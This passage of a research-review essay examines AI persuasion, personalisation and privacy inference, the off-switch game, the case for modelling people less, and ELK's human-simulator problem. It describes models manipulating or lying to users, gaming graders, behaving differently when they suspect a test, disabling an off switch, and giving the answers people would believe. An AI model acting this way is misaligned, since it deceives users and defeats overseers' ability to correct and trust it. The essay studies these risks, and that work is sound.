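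It also supports only part of the argument about user models. The model needed to recognise susceptible users in the therapy conversations, but in the booking task it could lie to everyone, because no user could see that the tool had failed.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

If the first premise matters in practice, a system with information about a person should persuade her more easily. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each hold a short online debate with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

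GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing participants' agreement than a human opponent without them. If 30% of people would otherwise have reached a certain level of agreement, 81% higher odds would raise that share to 44%.

This figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly reports it as the gain over a persuader that had no personal data. The odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had personal data than when it didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher.

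The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and said the difference was not significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). Personal data may still have helped GPT-4, but the study no longer establishes that it did. The same data did not detectably help human debaters.

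Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, they used 19 language models to try to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The table shows how much further different changes moved their opinions.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
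|---|---|
| Giving it, or training it on, personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |

No method of personalisation added more than 1 point, whereas simply instructing a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. The more persuasive models tended to make more factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also made those claims less accurate. So a company that wanted to mislead people about politics could gain more by having its chatbot make plausible factual claims than by studying its users.

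The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval is wide enough to include a small benefit from personal data, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more than it would in a longer conversation full of facts. In both studies, even a model with no profile could learn about people from what they wrote.

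The kind of information may also matter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, published in 2024, found that ChatGPT could write effective messages by matching them to psychological traits such as personality and moral values. Such traits may affect someone's decisions more than age or sex does.

### Experiments from 2026

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested personalised financial advice. Its 240 participants ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI system and ranked them again. The system argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, but kept the evidence and the recommendation the same.

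With tailored arguments, 59% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% without them. Tailored arguments also roughly doubled the odds that people moved further towards the system's ranking (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 3.4 times). Matching the system's conversational style to people's personalities had no reliable effect.

Tailoring arguments isn't always manipulative. Someone about to retire, for example, has good reason to hear more about risk. But this system used people's values to support a ranking that had nothing to do with those values. People noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, yet they didn't rate the system as more correct or trustworthy, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would miss the effect.

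In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) got the opposite result with 407 people. Participants read an expert recommendation about the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. One version used explanations based on the person's work, studies or hobbies, and another used a warm tone. Each change alone made the assistant less persuasive, and the two together did no better than the plain version.

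This is likely because the tailoring was irrelevant to the decision. A medical analogy may help a nurse understand a flood barrier, but it gives her no new reason to reject the barrier's budget. Her values, however, could give her a reason to prefer one stock to another.

Personalisation can also use signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo. In some conversations, the model secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. Before people knew about this, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.8 out of 7 in those conversations and 2.3 in the others. Across the whole study, opinions moved towards the model's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% without.

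The sample is very small, and Wei and colleagues always removed the data and the instructions together, so the data may not have caused the difference. The model also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements in conversations with sensing. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether the difference depended on the participant's own data or only on the model's more assertive style.

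Most of these experiments required people to discuss the topic on which the system was meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

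| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in a yes/no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because there were few chances to attempt it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

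This is good evidence that a chatbot would struggle to secretly change political opinions through everyday use. It is less reassuring about shopping or finance, because users often give the chatbot a chance to influence them by raising those subjects themselves, for example by asking which stock to buy.

### Inferring private traits from ordinary text

In many of these experiments, people supplied their personal details in a questionnaire, but a chatbot can often infer such details from conversation. Suppose a user writes, "My knees hurt all the way up Arthur's Seat, and my grandson had to keep waiting for me." The user is probably an older person who lives in or near Edinburgh, though they could be visiting.

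In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They found that models could do this on a scale not previously possible. Neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training prevented it. They also examined chatbots that ask harmless-sounding questions to draw out personal information.

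Removing names and addresses does little to stop these inferences because weak clues add up. Suppose 5% of people have a certain illness, and a message contains three independent clues that are each three times as likely to come from someone who has it. The odds rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of 59%. No single clue would look private enough to delete. The inference would be wrong for 41% of the people whose messages contain all three clues, and an insurer or employer could treat them unfairly because of an illness they don't have.

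Since 2023, such inferences have moved from research into products such as ChatGPT, which predicts users' ages. Users also give companies more information directly. Rahman and colleagues report that in June 2026, ChatGPT began letting people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for personalised advice.

Personalisation may affect how much people reveal. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile based on a survey, and some had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use. But personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, and the effects depended on the type of personalisation.

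### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which also bans emotion recognition at work, prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. It also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that these practices are illegal only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

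The sales assistant's warranty offer would therefore probably be legal under the AI Act, though consumer law might still apply. If the assistant used the same tactic to sell an expensive loan to someone already in debt, the ban might well apply. The Act would probably allow the health coach to exploit the man's shame, since the likely result is better health.

The requirement for significant harm stops the law from banning every pushy advertisement, but it can also exclude manipulation that does a little harm to each of many people. If a chatbot manipulated ten million people into wasting £5 each, they would lose £50 million in total, though perhaps none of them would suffer significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues give a similar reason for testing models for less serious harms. Another reason is that a developer can observe manipulative behaviour before releasing a model, whereas serious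 harm may become visible only afterwards.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have mentioned manipulation or related concepts in public documents about their models. Google went further in September 2025 by adding a formal threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations.

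Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, the company tests a model against an alert threshold meant to give warning before the model reaches the critical level. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google examines the risk more closely and prepares a response. It can still release a model that has reached the critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One factor in that judgement is whether other public models are similarly capable.

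Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. This category poorly fits the behaviour Williams and colleagues found, which models learned from training on users' ratings without anyone asking for it.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the tests that Google used for Gemini 3 Pro. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, finance or health. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive them. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and whether participants would then commit to an action or spend money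 on it.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. Laboratories therefore have to measure a model's effect on people as well as count its manipulative phrases.

The measure of success in these tests includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also had to discuss the chosen subject, so the tests may overstate how much influence a model would have in everyday use.

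Average effects could understate targeted manipulation. If a model moved 2% of people by 30 points on a 100-point scale and left everyone else alone, the average would change by only 0.6 points. A laboratory would have to look for small groups of people who had changed their minds a great deal to find such a model.

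## Whether safer AI would model people better or less

Testing can show that a model manipulates people. Some researchers propose a more drastic precaution, which is to build AI systems that have little information about people. Others want systems to know more about people, because without some model of them a system can't pursue what they want or recognise when they are correcting it.

The two sides often worry about different information. If a city asks an AI system to design its bus network, information about where people need to travel helps the system design a better network, while information about what city officials overlook could help it get a bad one approved.

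### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The system succeeds only if the person gets what she wants, so it has a reason to learn what that is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out three principles behind this idea, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

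Training a model on people's ratings rewards whatever the raters like. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that it also discourages the model from hedging or asking clarifying questions, since it has to get a high rating for each reply.

They tested an alternative in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Their assistant watched someone build a house and helped without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. When the assistant made the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest of the extra blocks.

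A simulated player completed 71% of the house with 200 actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 actions when working with the assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

This approach depends on modelling people well, because the assistant trained with simulated players and would have learned the wrong behaviour if they had acted unlike real ones. It also needed a collection of finished houses to serve as the true goals in training, and nobody has a similar collection of what people want from a financial adviser or a companion. The experiment therefore shows that assistance games can work on a large scale, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would make chatbots safer.

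### The off-switch

The main safety argument for assistance games is that they give a system a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose an assistant is thinking of booking a non-refundable holiday for a customer. It estimates a 60% chance that the trip would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the trip and she always judges rightly, she accepts it when it is good and refuses it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in five either way, waiting is worth

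0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

The next table adds the results for an assistant that is 95% sure the trip is good.

| What the assistant does | 60% sure, she never errs | 60% sure, she errs one time in five | 95% sure, she never errs | 95% sure, she errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once | −2 | −2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets her decide | 6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

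If she never makes a mistake, the assistant should let her decide, however confident it is. If she is wrong one time in five, it should book without asking once it is more than 89% sure. Acting without asking can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

They also derived a general formula. If the system's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of letting the person decide is

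σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how much the probability that she allows an action rises with its value to her, and C is the probability that she overrules the system's best guess. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, while a stronger expectation that the action is good or bad makes it less attractive. If her choices are unrelated to what is good for her, S is zero and waiting never helps. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

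The argument for deference therefore depends on how accurate the system's uncertainty is, and a more detailed model of the person could lead to worse decisions if it also made the system overconfident. An assistant that is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure will book the holiday without giving the customer a chance to stop it, and will lose 2 on average.

The system also needs an estimate of how often the person makes mistakes, which a manipulator would want to know. The calculation also assumes that her choices are evidence of what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish this.

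Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the system in their game can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision whether to switch it off. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A system that could read people well would have such a source.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines how even an AI assistant that perfectly shares a person's goals might withhold information from her for her benefit. For example, it might hide a false alarm that would lead her to make a bad decision.

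### When a crude model takes away control

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a person can lose control of a robot because its model of her is too simple. The person and the robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two, and only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the low shape needs the next block at the side.

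The robot starts out 75% sure that she wants the tall shape. In fact she wants the low one, so she puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people choose at random among the moves that advance their goal, so someone who wanted the tall shape would have made this move half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the low shape rises from 25% to only

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

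The robot therefore puts the last block on top, which completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side, with the same result, so no move gets her the shape she wants.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would make that clear by putting a block on top, so the robot now takes a block at the side to mean she wants the low one. She can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

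If someone wants the tall shape but puts a block at the side without thinking about how the robot will interpret it, this robot will build the wrong shape. Earlier critics raised similar objections. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if the assumption is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what people do, so they have more control over the result.

Systems may also need to model people to foresee harm. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody can reliably predict what a large neural network will do, so it needs a separate guardrail that can veto its actions. A guardrail that modelled only physics could stop a robot from dropping a kettle on someone's foot, but not an assistant from forwarding a private message to the wrong colleague. Worden concludes that the guardrail must model people's social and mental worlds too. It would then work only as well as it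 predicted people, and current systems often get such predictions wrong.

### The case for modelling people less

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the opposite case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were writing about future systems with general intelligence, and they wanted more work on systems that don't model people, alongside the existing work on systems that do. Their main argument is about independent checks:

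1. People check a system's work by judging whether it looks good to them.
2. A system that models people has information about what looks good to them, as well as about what is good.
3. When the system searches for work that people will approve of, it may find something that only looks good.
4. So people's approval is weaker evidence of good work if the system models people.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the subject. A pupil who does this may get high marks, but they are a less reliable measure of what she knows.

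Suppose half of the bus networks a system proposes are good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved networks are good. If the system learns to make bad networks look convincing, so that officials approve 60% of them, only 60% of the approved networks are good.

A system that has information about officials' blind spots may or may not exploit it, depending on what its training rewards. Training on people's ratings rewards approval, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model trained this way learned to single out susceptible users.

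Information about people may also improve the designs. If information about passengers made 80% of the second system's networks good, 86% of the ones officials approved would be good. That is close to the 90% for the system without such information, and officials would reject far fewer designs. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is therefore strongest where flaws are hard to see and a bad design would do great damage.

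Avoiding models of people doesn't completely remove the problem. If engineers adjust a system each time officials spot a flaw, they may end up with one whose flaws are hard to spot. Kumar and Garrabrant think this effect is weaker, because it occurs only when engineers revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

They also worry about programming mistakes. A mistake that made a system pursue the opposite of its objective would do much more harm if the objective were human welfare than if it were solving puzzles. A mistake could also turn a system with a good model of human psychology into one that manipulates people, because the two are similar in design. And if a system cared about what people value, outsiders could try to control it by threatening those things.

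Garrabrant later explained this similarity more precisely in a 2021 conversation with the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, recorded in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He saw the main danger as overseers being unable to tell the two kinds of system apart. He thought that with 20 years of effort, people might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that modelled people was trying to manipulate them.

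### Detailed simulations of people

Kumar and Garrabrant's most speculative argument is that an AI system could mistreat the models of people it runs. People matter morally because of properties such as the ability to feel pain, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might share those properties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such mistreatment "mind crime". A stored note that a customer prefers email doesn't raise this problem, but nobody knows how detailed a simulation would have to be to raise it.

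A related risk is that a system might predict goal-directed people by creating internal parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people increases this risk only slightly.

### Can a system avoid modelling people?

The most serious objection is that systems trained on human text learn to model people anyway, because doing so helps them predict what people will write. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence of this.

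Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Since then, language models have become the main kind of general-purpose AI. Keeping today's chatbots from modelling people would mean starting again with different training data, so the practical question is how to control the use of their models of people.

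Even a system that never saw human text might learn something about people from its task. A bus network is designed for passengers, and a puzzle contains clues about its author. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that it is unclear how to make such a system useful. People would have to specify every task precisely, because the system couldn't work out what they meant.

Shah also argues that supervising a system teaches it about its supervisors. If people grade only results, such as whether a proof is correct, the system may learn little about them, but if they also grade its reasoning, it learns what kind of reasoning they approve of. Grading the reasoning could help people catch manipulation, so they may have to give up some of that protection to keep the system from learning about them.

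Shah and Garrabrant both thought it plausible that powerful systems are easier to oversee if they don't model people. They disagreed mainly about whether such systems could do enough good to justify much research effort. Shah thought success without modelling people was much less likely, while Garrabrant thought even a small chance deserved more attention than it was getting. Shah also favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. This is the most practical version of the case for modelling people less, since a company can choose which products to build even if it can't remove what its models have learned.

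### The human simulator problem

A system with a model of people might also learn to say what they would believe instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains this with an AI system that operates a complicated vault to guard a diamond while people watch through a camera. The people train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which they are confident of the answer.

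The system could learn to answer in two ways. It could act as a direct translator, Christiano and colleagues' term for a system that reports what its own information implies about the diamond. Or it could act as a human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
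| A thief has taken it and the camera works | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and the camera shows an old picture | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only the first two situations, both methods score perfectly, so nobody can tell from the scores which one the system has learned. Labelling mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong because the camera misled them. The direct translator then scores 99% and the human simulator 100%, so training favours the human simulator.

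Asking the system whether it is honest is not a useful test, because an honest system would say yes and so would one that says whatever the questioner is most likely to believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with an imaginary conversation.

A direct translator needs some model of people, although the problem seems to support the case for modelling them less, since a system with no such model couldn't simulate them. If the system represents the diamond's position as three coordinates, it has to use people's concepts, though not their mistakes, to translate these into something a person would understand, such as "inside the vault".

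*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers whether developers could prevent the problem by withholding information about people from the system. Christiano doubts this would work, because the things people make reveal how they think, and training a system to answer their questions reveals more. He also dislikes any safety method that depends on hiding the same facts from increasingly capable systems, and prefers methods that would work even if the system modelled people well. He might reconsider if the other approaches failed.

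Another proposal was to reward a system when its answers changed with its internal state, because a human simulator could otherwise ignore much of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a human simulator could use its internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the answers a person would find plausible, which would make its answers more varied but no more honest.

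These are mostly arguments about what a system could learn, not observations of what systems usually do. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) says a direct translator might be the natural thing for a network to learn, but looks for a method that would work even if it isn't.

### Models of graders

The same problem arises with graders, the people or programs that score a model's answers during training. If a model gets high marks for a bug fix whenever its explanation convinces the grader, it can earn them by fixing the bug or by learning which explanations the grader accepts. Collecting less personal data from customers wouldn't prevent this, because the model learns about the grader from the marks it receives.

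Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, warned about this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that such training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That forecast depends on much more than grading, such as how quickly AI improves. The claim about grading has more direct support, including the research on flattery and the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

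Paul Christiano said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that better graders should work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

Modelling people less is at best a partial solution here. If the grader is a program, a model can learn to exploit its weaknesses without modelling people at all. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some recent models often suspect that a task is a test. This makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

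### Four middle courses

Developers have options between modelling people as well as possible and not modelling them at all. Suppose a customer has checked her bank balance five times since midnight, and the bank's assistant infers with 70% confidence that she is worried about money, though she might instead be waiting for her wages. The assistant could use that inference in several ways, which the bank could combine.

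| Course | Example | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask instead of inferring | "Is there something you're trying to check?" | Her choice about what to reveal, and accuracy if she answers truthfully | Her time, and perhaps some embarrassment |
| State uncertainty | "If you're worried about a payment, I can list what's due." | Her chance to correct a wrong guess | Longer and vaguer replies |
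| Show her the profile | A settings page that says "may be worried about money" | Her ability to find and challenge errors | Effort to read it, and possible distress |
| Limit the use | The assistant may explain her bills but may not offer her a loan because she seems worried | Her interests, even if the inference is right | Sales for the bank, some useful offers for her, and the expense of checking |

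Asking avoids acting on a wrong guess, but it can leave the bank with more sensitive information than before. If she says she can't pay her rent, the bank's 70% guess becomes a confirmed fact. Asking therefore protects her privacy only if the bank also limits what it does with the answer. If Laidlaw and colleagues are right that training on ratings discourages questions, developers would also have to change what they reward.

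In the holiday example, suppose the customer errs one time in five. An assistant that is rightly 95% sure but acts as if it were 60% sure asks her when it should have booked, and loses 8.5 − 7.4 = 1.1 on average. One that should be 60% sure but acts as if it were 95% sure books when it should have asked, and loses 3.2 − (−2) = 5.2. With these numbers, an overconfident assistant loses nearly five times as much as an underconfident one. The difference would shrink if bad holidays did less harm or if each question took up much of her time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so developers should aim for accurate confidence instead of as much doubt as possible.

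A visible profile helps most when the system keeps its information in writing. For information inside a neural network, the bank would need something like Chen and colleagues' dashboard, whose readings can be wrong. Correcting an entry achieves little if the system's behaviour stays the same, as happened with the film recommender. And if the system were rewarded in training for showing profiles that satisfied customers, it could learn to show them a profile they liked instead of the one it used.

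These three courses mainly protect the customer from mistakes and secrecy. If the assistant correctly infers that she is worried and uses this to sell her an expensive loan, she needs limits on what the assistant may be used for. Some developers already recommend such limits. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes models trained to imitate human thinking, including its biases, and advises against using them in automated negotiation, political messaging or the manipulation of customers. This advice leaves the models available for research and discourages some of the uses that could do most harm, but anyone who downloads the models can ignore it.

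Limits are also hard to check when the information is spread through a neural network rather than stored in a separate file. An auditor could instead examine what the system does, for example by comparing the loan offers that worried and calm customers receive when their finances are similar. But she would need to know which customers were worried, so enforcing a limit on inferring emotions may require someone to infer them.

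None of the four courses would reveal an answer that a system had shaped to satisfy its grader. To detect such answers, people need checks that don't depend on their own impressions. For example, city officials can find out whether a bus network works by counting its passengers a year after it opens, but not by judging how convincing the plan looks.
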